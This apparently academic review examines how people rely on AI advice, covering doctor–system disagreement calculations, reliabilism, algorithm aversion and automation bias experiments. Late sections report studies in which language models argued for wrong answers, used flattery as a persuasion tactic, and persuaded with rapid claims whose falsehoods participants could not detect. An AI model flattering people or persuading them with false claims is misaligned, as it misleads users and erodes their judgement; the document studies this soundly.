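The doctor and the system disagree in 34 of the 100 cases, and the system is right in 27 of these, or 79%. They agree in the other 66 and are right in 63, or 95%. A strict preemptionist would be 90% confident in the system's answer in every case. That figure is correct on average, but the doctor's opinion helps separate the safer cases from the riskier ones. Using it improves the expected Brier score from 0.090 to 0.084.

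Both approaches always pick the same answer, but they can lead to different treatment. Suppose the system's answer is "no infection", the doctor thinks there is one, and missing an infection would do five times as much harm as an unnecessary course of antibiotics. The doctor should treat if the probability of infection is above one in six, or about 17%. A preemptionist puts that probability at 10% and withholds the antibiotics, while a doctor who counts both opinions puts it at 21% and gives them.

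If the two mistakes are equally bad, the doctor should go with the system unless there is further evidence. The odds in the system's favour are 27 to 7, or about 3.9 to 1. To justify overriding the system's recommendation, a new fact must be more than about 3.9 times as likely if the doctor is right as if the system is right.

Suppose a nurse mentions that the patient had shaking chills, which nobody entered in the record. If 40% of infected patients like this one have chills and 8% of uninfected patients do, the chills favour infection by 5 to 1. The doctor now has a 56% chance of being right, so an override is narrowly justified. If 20% of uninfected patients have chills, they favour infection by only 2 to 1, and the system still has a 66% chance of being right. A doctor who already took the chills into account when forming the first opinion can't count them again.

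**Correlated errors.** Doctors and software may well make the same mistakes, because they often read the same record and developers train some systems on doctors' past decisions. The next table keeps the accuracies at 90% and 70% and varies how often both are wrong.

| Both wrong, per 100 cases | Answer right when they agree | System right when they disagree | Strength a new fact needs |
|---|---|---|---|
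| 0 | 100% | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 3 (independent errors) | 95% | 79% | 3.9 to 1 |
| 6 | 92% | 86% | 6 to 1 |
| 7.5 | 90% | 90% | 9 to 1 |

The more errors the doctor and the system share, the fewer of the system's mistakes the doctor can catch, and the more likely a disagreement is to be the doctor's mistake. Agreement also becomes less reassuring. In the last row, the doctor agrees with the system three times out of four whether the system is right or wrong, so the doctor's opinion adds nothing and preemption is exactly correct. A doctor at the bedside cannot know which row applies, but a hospital could estimate it if staff wrote down their own answers before seeing the system's.

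The system's 90% accuracy is an average, and its accuracy can vary between cases. It might be right for 95% of most patients but only 45% of the tenth who have a leaking valve. A doctor who is right 70% of the time in both groups could recognise the valve patients, decide those cases alone and raise overall accuracy to 92.5%. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a system together do better than either would alone. If the doctor instead overrode a random tenth of cases, accuracy would fall to 88%. Overriding the system therefore improves on always deferring only if more than half of the patients the doctor picks out have a leaking valve. This threshold quantifies the preemptionist's worry about novel evidence, and only experiments can show whether people reach it.

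A system's average accuracy can also be a poor guide to one kind of output. Suppose the hospital moves the same software to a ward where only 10% of patients are infected. Among 100 patients, it correctly flags 9 of the 10 infected ones and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90, so a flag is right only half the time. If the doctor thinks a flagged patient is not infected, the probability that the system is right falls to 30%. The doctor should then override the flag, even though the system is right far more often than the doctor overall.

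Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, discusses how to choose between AI systems that give conflicting answers, which the philosopher Rico Hauswald calls the "subject/2-AI" problem. If two systems are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, then when they disagree each is equally likely to be right. The opinion of a doctor who is right 70% of the time then decides the matter. A preemptionist can allow this by saying that neither system is an authority once they conflict, but only if the doctor still has an opinion of their own.

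### Reliability as a substitute for transparency

These calculations assume the 90% figure is correct. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) compares two accounts of what entitles a doctor to believe the output of a system whose steps are opaque.

On the first view, justification comes from transparency. A person is justified in believing an output if and only if someone shows, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at it, and the person has reason to believe this explanation is correct. For example, if an algorithm predicts that a patient has flu, an explanation program might highlight sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

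Durán prefers the second answer, computational reliabilism, which he and Formanek first developed for computer simulations. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. To achieve this, people must have specified, coded and maintained it using various reliability indicators. Durán understands reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, so a good track record is only evidence of reliability.

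He sorts the indicators into three types and illustrates them with BenevolentAI, software that searched biomedical data and suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19.

| Type of indicator | What it covers | Example from BenevolentAI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Validation, error rates, data handling, methods that have worked before | A search method with a record of success on similar problems |
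| Computer-based scientific practice | Accepted theories and expert knowledge built into the software | A graph of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs |
| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication, acceptance or rejection by other researchers | Published warnings about immunodeficient patients, which the team accepted |

The same indicators can count against a system. Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine whose software errors led to radiation overdoses. Durán points to its poor testing, cryptic error messages and lack of backup safety mechanisms.

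Durán's main example of an unreliable system is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network reached an AUROC of 0.954. Durán reads this as about 95% correct classification, but AUROC is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%. They took this as evidence against overfitting, in which a network learns the quirks of its examples instead of a general pattern.

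Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing that someone is a criminal on the basis of the network's score, however accurate the network is. What counts as a crime depends on law and society, and Wu and Zhang built the network without connecting it to criminology or psychology. In his view, transparency would not have exposed the problem, because the researchers could have pointed to the facial features behind the score.

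The example seems to weaken the case for relying on accuracy more than the case for transparency. Accuracy in testing is one of Durán's own technical indicators, and examining the features might have shown that the network was picking up something irrelevant. Durán concedes that explanation methods could in principle show that a system ignored what matters scientifically.

There is also some tension with his definition, because if the network stayed right about new people, most of its outputs would be true, and it is unclear why they would not be justified. The other indicators are probably best read as evidence about whether the accuracy will last. Without an accepted theory linking faces to crime, there is little reason to expect success on one set of photographs to carry over to the general population.

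In another of Durán's cases, transparency revealed a misleading pattern. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that models trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, but doctors had assumed that all patients received the same baseline care, and these patients had received different care because of their asthma. A doctor who sent them home because of the low score could have put them in danger. Caruana's team could see the pattern because they used models that people can read. Computational reliabilism can count such a discovery as one more indicator, so it need not compete with transparency.

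"Most of the time" is also a weak standard for making a decision. The doctor in the worked example is right 70% of the time, so both the doctor and the system are reliable in Durán's sense. Choosing between them requires knowing how reliable each is for this kind of case.

### What a user can inspect

Durán's account doesn't require the user to know anything about the indicators. It is externalist, meaning that a belief can be justified by facts the believer doesn't know. Suppose two doctors see the same dose on identical screens, one from a well-made system and the other from a careless copy. On this account, only the first doctor is justified in believing the dose is right, though neither can tell which system they are using. The account may be right about justification, but it doesn't help either doctor decide what to do.

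Durán accepts that people have limited access to some indicators. Developers don't document every line of code, and a model's performance depends partly on settings that vary between researchers. A doctor at the bedside can't examine any of this, or repeat a validation on hundreds of thousands of patient encounters. But the doctor can ask whether anyone has tested the current version at this hospital, on which patients, and with how many known outcomes.

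It matters that the test was local, because a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark used it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement. This disagreement doesn't prove that the software was wrong, but it means that its reputation in the United States was not enough to show that it was reliable in those hospitals.

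The doctor gets answers to these questions from other people, and so relies on the developers, auditors and hospital staff who vouch for the system. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes a widely accepted view that scientists who depend on work they can't inspect need to trust one another, and that such trust is only possible between agents who can be held accountable. For software, those agents are the people who validated it, if the user can find out who they are and what they tested.

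Lange holds that a system deserves deference only if it has stayed accurate over time, its reliability continues to be checked, and users have some way to notice when one of the four conditions applies. He thinks few current systems easily meet this standard, and that narrow medical imaging systems come closest when they have been through rigorous clinical validation.

### Whether an accurate system is an expert

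Some scholars go further and argue that a highly accurate AI system has expertise and authority over people, and that people are therefore obliged to rely on it. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reject this. They argue that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems lack and intellectual abilities that these systems do not show. IBME's *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's institute of biomedical ethics, adds that AI systems can have only weak authority, and only in certain contexts.

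Ferrario and colleagues think that a person and a system together can be an expert. In their view, someone who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking forms a hybrid agent with it, and questions of trust and obligation should be about that agent. The proposal fits a radiologist who knows a program's weaknesses and corrects for them. It fits much less well if the radiologist approves every output, because the radiologist then contributes no understanding.

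Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison between AI and experts against Boisseau's objections. They say the comparison is meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, and that it never depended on AI being an expert. They also say that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Lange finds it intuitively compelling that AI systems already serve as epistemic authorities, and he therefore rejects definitions that require an authority to have beliefs. Anyone who doubts the intuition will find this circular. Bell would rather leave the human concepts as they are, and suggests modelling AI systems as if they were human testifiers where the comparison helps, while keeping track of the differences.

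A doctor can have reason to defer to the software whether or not it understands sepsis. Doctors already defer to thermometers about temperature, and thermometers understand nothing. The disagreement calculation needs only the two accuracies and how much the two sets of errors overlap. But understanding does matter for unusual patients, because the accuracy figures are a poor guide to them. An expert who understands sepsis may notice that a patient is unlike any they have treated, and say so. Software may produce a dose for that patient as it would for any other, unless its developers built in a way for it to abstain. So even if the software is more accurate on average, the doctor has a reason to watch for cases outside its domain.

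### Grading a decision before the outcome is known

Researchers often call reliance on a system appropriate if the person accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. By this standard, a doctor who accepts wrong output shows overreliance, and one who rejects correct output shows underreliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this standard outcome-graded reliance and argues against it.

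Nobody can apply the standard until the result is known, and it can give opposite grades to identical decisions. Suppose two loan applications contain the same details, and the system predicts that neither applicant is likely to default. A lender approves both, then one borrower repays and the other defaults. By this standard, the lender relied on the system appropriately for the borrower who repaid and inappropriately for the one who defaulted, despite having no way to tell the two cases apart.

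Outcome grades can also be near-perfect when decisions are poor. Fok and Weld imagine an image-labelling task with 1,000 possible labels and a system that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let users see when it is right. Two users, Avery and Blake, are 80% and 50% accurate on their own. Both accept the system's correct answers and otherwise decide for themselves, which raises their accuracy to 82% and 55%. Both get near-perfect marks for reliance, although Blake is still wrong almost half the time.

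Fok and Weld prefer a strategy-graded standard of reliance. Reliance is appropriate if the person accepts the output when the system can be expected to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system is right 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the system when uncertain. Following it is still appropriate even if the output turns out to be one of the rare errors.

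For uncheckable projections, it is fairer to judge a decision only by what people could have known when they made it. For the sepsis dose, this may be the only workable standard, since nobody will ever see what the other dose would have done. Whether the doctor is morally responsible for a bad result is a separate question.

A strategy grade depends on the information used to form the expectation. If users know only past accuracy, their best policy is always to follow the better performer. When that is the system, the pair can never do better than the system alone. Users can improve on this if they know when the system tends to fail. In Fok and Weld's example, an experienced photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Knowing which outputs are less trustworthy also helps, as with the flags on the ward where infection was rare. Fok and Weld argue that explanations seldom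 add much unless they help the user verify the output.

The standard has two weaknesses. Users may misjudge how accurate they are compared with the system, and Fok and Weld warn that the user and system together may then perform worse. It would make sense to base the grade on the figures a careful user could have found, since otherwise an overconfident doctor could justify any override. Fok and Weld also tell users to follow whichever is more likely to be correct, which ignores that some mistakes do more harm than others. In the antibiotics example, the doctor was right to treat even though the system's "no infection" was probably correct.

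A hospital that grades its doctors this way still has to count past patients' outcomes, because that is the only way it can know that the system is right 90% of the time.

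## How much weight people give to machine advice

Even if a hospital has counted the outcomes and knows how accurate its software is, its doctors still have to give the software's output the right amount of weight. Psychologists study this with the judge-advisor experiment, which has three steps:

1. The participant, called the judge, makes a first estimate alone.
2. The participant receives advice, usually a number with a label saying whether it came from an algorithm or from other people.
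3. The participant makes a final estimate, which may be the same as the first. Researchers often pay a bonus if it is accurate.

The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved as a share of the distance to the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of death at 20%, the software estimates 60%, and the doctor then settles on 30%. The doctor has given the software's estimate a weight of (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.25. The weight would be 0 if the doctor had ignored the software and 1 if the doctor had adopted its figure.

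The formula fails when the advice matches the first estimate, because it divides by zero. It also exaggerates small changes when the two are close. A doctor who starts at 58%, sees advice of 60% and ends at 64% gets a weight of 3. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reset values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, keep these values because they show that someone overshot the advice or moved away from it.

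The same average weight can also result from very different behaviour. A group averages 0.5 if everyone moves halfway to the advice, and also if half the group adopts the advice and the other half ignores it. Outside the laboratory, there may be no first estimate. If the recommended dose is already on the screen when the doctor opens the record, nobody can say what the doctor would have chosen without it.

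### The right weight

A high weight is only good if the advice deserves it. If the judge's and the adviser's errors are independent and neither leans high or low on average, the weight that gives the smallest expected squared error is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_J^2}{\sigma_J^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

where $\sigma_J$ and $\sigma_A$ are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the judge's and the adviser's errors. Two equally good guessers should meet halfway, at 0.5. If the adviser's errors are typically half as large, the best weight is 0.8. According to Logg and colleagues, people usually move only 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's advice, when 50% would serve them better.

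When a projection cannot be checked, $\sigma_A$ is often unknown. Without a relevant track record, nobody can tell whether a weight of 0.25 is too low or too high.

The weight people give to advice also doesn't show whether they follow it in the right cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between two losses. One comes from relying on a system too much or too little overall, and the other comes from failing to distinguish the cases where the system does better from those where the person does. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI model that was right 75% of the time, different ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told correct advice from flawed advice.

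### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people would bet on a statistical model after seeing how it performed. In their first study, 361 participants played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done. One group first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a second made 15 forecasts and saw how those turned out, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

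Choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. The effect appeared in all four studies that varied what participants saw, including one in which the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts. In two of the studies, participants ranked American states by their number of air passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

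Across all five studies, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and a human's, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Even these people tended to favour the model less after seeing its forecasts. When Dietvorst and colleagues analysed only this group, the drop was still statistically significant in three of the four studies.

Lower confidence in the model may explain this. On a scale from 1 to 5, people in the first study who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.49, against 3.04 in the control group. People who had seen only their own errors rated their confidence in themselves at 2.47, against 2.70 in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants seem to have forgiven their own larger mistakes more readily than the model's smaller ones.

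Participants had to let the algorithm make all ten forecasts or none, a more restrictive choice than most users of advisory systems face. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same team found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg and colleagues ran judge-advisor experiments that gave everyone the same advice and varied only the label. The advice was an average of other people's guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it to either those people or an algorithm.

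| What participants estimated | Number of participants | Weight if labelled as an algorithm's | Weight if labelled as other people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's body weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' positions in next week's chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much one stranger would like another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

People gave more weight to the algorithm each time. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the third experiment, the researchers on average expected the opposite.

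Appreciation here means preferring an algorithm to a person, and people can do that while still giving the algorithm too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 participants, some received a guess from one person picked at random out of 314, and others received an algorithm's output based on all 314 guesses. The right weight was about 0.5 for the single guess and nearly 1 for the algorithm's output (the formula gives 314/315 if the errors are independent). Participants gave the single guess a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's output a weight of 0.34, about a third of the right weight.

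### Why the two findings differ

Most of the conflict disappears when we consider whether participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake. Participants in the second set of experiments never had. Dietvorst's control groups hadn't either, and Logg and colleagues point out that those groups preferred the model or were indifferent. People seem to begin with a fairly good opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see errors.

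People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgement is the alternative. Logg and colleagues borrowed Dietvorst's air-passenger task, left out the feedback, and had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore confidence in one's own judgement.

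Logg and colleagues gave four estimation tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 American national security professionals, including a forecast of whether the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, and when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The two groups differed in more than expertise (67 of the 70 professionals were men, for example), but the result casts some doubt on the idea that experienced users will benefit most from good software.

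The type of task is a weaker explanation. In earlier studies that Logg and colleagues review, people preferred friends to software for recommending books, films and jokes, and people imagining themselves as patients were more likely to follow a recommendation for surgery from a doctor than from a computer. These preferences may be sensible, since a friend knows the person's taste and the doctor may be the better judge. The experiment on romantic attraction shows that a subjective question doesn't by itself make people averse to machine advice, though its participants were predicting a stranger's taste and not choosing a date for themselves.

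### When errors stay hidden

If people lose trust in an algorithm because they see it make mistakes, they may keep their initial trust in a system whose mistakes they never see. This is an inference from Dietvorst's experiments, in which participants learned the true answers within minutes. People using a 25-year projection or a sepsis dose recommendation get no such feedback.

Ahn and colleagues directly tested the effect of feedback. They had 1,511 people predict whether couples from a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revise each prediction after seeing a model's. After each revision, three of the six groups learned what the couple had actually wanted, while the other three were never told.

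Feedback increased the average weight people gave the model, contrary to the simple inference. The researchers had deliberately chosen a task on which AI does better than people, so the feedback often made the model look good. But if people followed the model and it turned out to be further off than their own first guess, even one such failure made them trust it markedly less on later couples, and they often moved away from its advice. Feedback also led more people to overshoot, so accuracy improved much less than trust did.

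Dietvorst's model also outperformed its users, but feedback made people less likely to choose it. The two experiments may have had different results because participants had to make different commitments. Someone who can take part of the advice on each case has less reason to reject a model over one bad forecast than someone who must rely on it for ten forecasts.

People can therefore trust a good system less when its outcomes are hidden. A bad system is the more worrying case, and Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.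 The fifth measured how much participants still trusted the model.

| | Model had been right every time | Model had been wrong every time |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | Persuaded 67% of the time | Persuaded 21% of the time |
| Participants never learned the correct answers | Persuaded 38% of the time | Persuaded 48% of the time |

Without feedback, the two kinds of model were about equally persuasive. People's reliance tended to be high from the start, rather than growing gradually when the model was good, and it fell only when they had evidence that the model was wrong.

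This is the most direct support for the inference about hidden errors. The questions were a reasonable stand-in for uncheckable projections because people were bad at judging the answers themselves. Students in a pilot test got 47% right, slightly worse than chance. However, real advisory systems are seldom wrong every time, and people would presumably take longer to detect a system that was wrong less often, even with feedback. Jones and colleagues also cite experiments in which people adapted to human advisers without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own, so plausible errors are more likely than absurd ones to go unnoticed when outcomes are hidden.

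People who can't see outcomes may judge a model by other signs, such as whether it agrees with them. Ahn and colleagues describe a study by Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin in which people with little performance feedback judged a model's reliability this way. Agreement is a poor guide when the model and the user miss the same things.

Because of the selective labels problem, a judge may learn that a released defendant with a low risk score reoffended, but never that a detained defendant with a high score would not have reoffended. If seeing errors makes people averse to using a score, judges would lose faith in low scores faster than in high ones, even if the score errs equally often in both directions. No experiment described here has tested this prediction.

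### Knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether knowledge of AI protects people against misplaced trust. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national security context, with help from a human or an AI aid.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice in place of other information. This bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overrate themselves. The researchers measured people's knowledge and did not assign it, so the results can't show what a training course would do. They do suggest that a short introduction to AI could remove users' wariness before it teaches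 them where the system fails.

A favourable attitude to AI can also go with poorer judgement. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them real and half synthetic, with guidance that supposedly came from people or from AI. The guidance was right only half the time, no better than chance. Among participants who thought it came from AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. There was no such link with trust in people among those who thought the guidance came from people. The finding is a correlation, and participants who favoured AI may have differed from the rest in other ways.

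Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI in the right cases, and 20 of them used novices as participants. They also warn against treating trust, an attitude, as the same thing as reliance, a behaviour.

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four diagnostic studies, including ones on X-rays, MRI scans and heart traces. The clinicians' final decisions agreed with the AI up to 81% of the time, but the AI's influence on the quality of those decisions varied a good deal and was greatest for X-rays. With MRI scans, clinicians held on to their first judgements so strongly that they lost much of the possible benefit.

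Clinicians can agree with a program often even if it rarely changes their decisions, because they often reach the same answer on their own. Suppose a radiologist and a program agree on 75 of 100 scans before the radiologist sees the program's output. If the radiologist then switches to the program's answer on five of the other 25, they agree on 80. A hospital that records only final decisions might report that the radiologist follows the program 80% of the time, although the program changed only five decisions. The hospital also can't tell from the agreement rate whether those five changes were improvements or mistakes.

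### When the adviser can argue

Until recently, most advisory systems produced a number, a category or a warning. A language model can defend its recommendation, answer objections and try another argument if the first fails. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with a language model were substantially more persuasive than a static message stating which answer was correct. In an experiment with feedback, people followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Across their experiments, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success.

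In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured how persuasive AI models can be when instructed to persuade. In the first three of its four studies, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it in text with an AI or a person, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. For comparison, other participants chatted about something unrelated to politics.

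| Human opponents | AI's lead, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many returned for a second attempt after training against the AI that had beaten them, and still lost by 4.1 points. In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. On average, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than those who had only the unrelated chat, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

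The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it said more. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and was no longer more persuasive than the retrained debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

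Participants couldn't tell false claims from true ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their conversation partner had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. In a typical 14-minute conversation, the AI made more than two claims a minute, too fast for anyone to look them up.

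Opinions about policy differ from clinical decisions. The participants were paid volunteers who had little to lose by changing their minds, while a doctor has training, a patient and a reputation to consider. The AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later, but this is less reassuring when a doctor has to choose a dose within the hour. Developers also do not normally instruct a clinical system to persuade people. Campagner and colleagues reserve the word persuasion for deliberate attempts to change someone's mind and count a system's other effects on decisions as influence, though a doctor at the bedside may not be able to tell the two apart.

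Being persuaded by advice is different from checking it. Suppose a language model's arguments persuade 60% of doctors when its recommended dose is right and 50% when it is wrong. A doctor who is persuaded then has evidence of only 1.2 to 1 in favour of the dose, whereas the shaking chills in the earlier example favoured an infection by 5 to 1. The doctor may feel far more certain after a good argument than after a nurse's passing remark about chills, although the remark is much better evidence.

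An argument can still help if it points the doctor to something checkable, such as a blood result showing that the patient's kidney function has worsened since noon.

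## Automation bias and the effects of long use

A doctor given an automated recommendation may never look at the blood result that would show the recommendation is wrong. Researchers who studied automated cockpits in the 1990s called this automation bias. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues defined it as using automated cues in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing", and *Michael is better than Mehmet* applies their definition to hiring software.

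Automation bias can cause commission errors, such as when a doctor gives a wrong dose because the software recommended it. It can also cause omission errors, such as when a doctor misses a patient's decline because the software gave no warning.

Complacency is a lapse in attention in which someone checks a system less than they should because they expect it to work. It can last for months without causing any error, as long as the system makes none. It is also hard to infer from a single missed error, because a doctor who checks one output in five, and has good reason to check no more, will still miss some mistakes.

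### The flight experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic test, which compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always right.

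| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | 6.01 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(Skitka does not state the 6.01, but the totals imply it, give or take rounding. For the unannounced events, any button press counted as noticing.)

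Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the gap as cause for alarm about modern cockpit design. The totals are less alarming, since the students with the aid handled five more events correctly than those who worked alone. Someone who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88, almost exactly the average for the students who had it. Someone who glanced at the gauges each time would have scored higher still.

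The aid prevented about 11 mistakes where it was right and caused about 6 where it failed. If the mistakes it caused each did more than 1.8 times as much harm as those it prevented, the students would have been better off without it. In a real cockpit they might well do more harm than that, for instance if a false fire warning led a pilot to shut down a healthy engine.

### Why people stop checking

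Researchers have proposed several causes of automation bias. People may save effort by relying on the system instead of checking for themselves, or learn to trust it because it is usually right. They may have too much else to attend to, or assume that a computer's judgement is better than their own.

Trust can't fully explain the students' errors. On average they thought about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when 94% were, and they knew the gauges never failed. Trust still made some difference, since students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, and those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more.

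A person who follows a computer's wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and still believed the computer. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined they were flying a plane when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. In each of 18 versions, the students read how often each source was right and chose which engine to shut down. They followed the more reliable source and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. Another 69 students, given a similar scenario about a car, also showed no preference for the computer on average.

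Skitka concludes that people in the flight task made commission errors because they failed to check the gauges, rather than simply discounting what they showed. This fits the effort-saving explanation, because people in the scenarios did not have to look for the information themselves. But the scenarios also involved no joystick and no time pressure, and printing reliability figures strongly hints that people should use them. The averages also obscured a split between people who leaned towards the computer and people who leaned towards the gauges.

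Divided attention is a plausible cause of the omission errors, since the joystick task never stopped. However, students with the aid tracked the target no better than students without it and rated the work as equally hard, so there is no sign that the aid freed attention for tracking. Skitka didn't vary the workload, so the experiment can't show how many events the students would have missed with nothing else to do.

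In another experiment with the same task, 48 pairs made about as many errors as 48 people working alone, although each co-pilot also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no significant difference. Telling people about automation bias in advance reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors. That seems reasonable, because seeing an instruction on the screen reminds people to be suspicious of it, but they get no such reminder when an announcement is missing.

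There is less evidence that computers have a special authority. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to trust expert advice too much.

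Professional pilots are also prone to automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays, and those who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" warning signs that they expected but that had never appeared. An automated message may therefore affect what people think they have seen, which the written scenarios could not test. If so, a doctor's later account is poor evidence of whether they checked the chart.

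### Wrong advice in medicine

Medical researchers have since run similar tests with AI, usually by mixing wrong advice with correct advice. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard breast-imaging scale. They saw suggestions presented as the output of a new AI product but written by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

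| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Experience also helped in an experiment on ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, where wrong advice misled medical students most and clinicians with 11 or more years of experience least.

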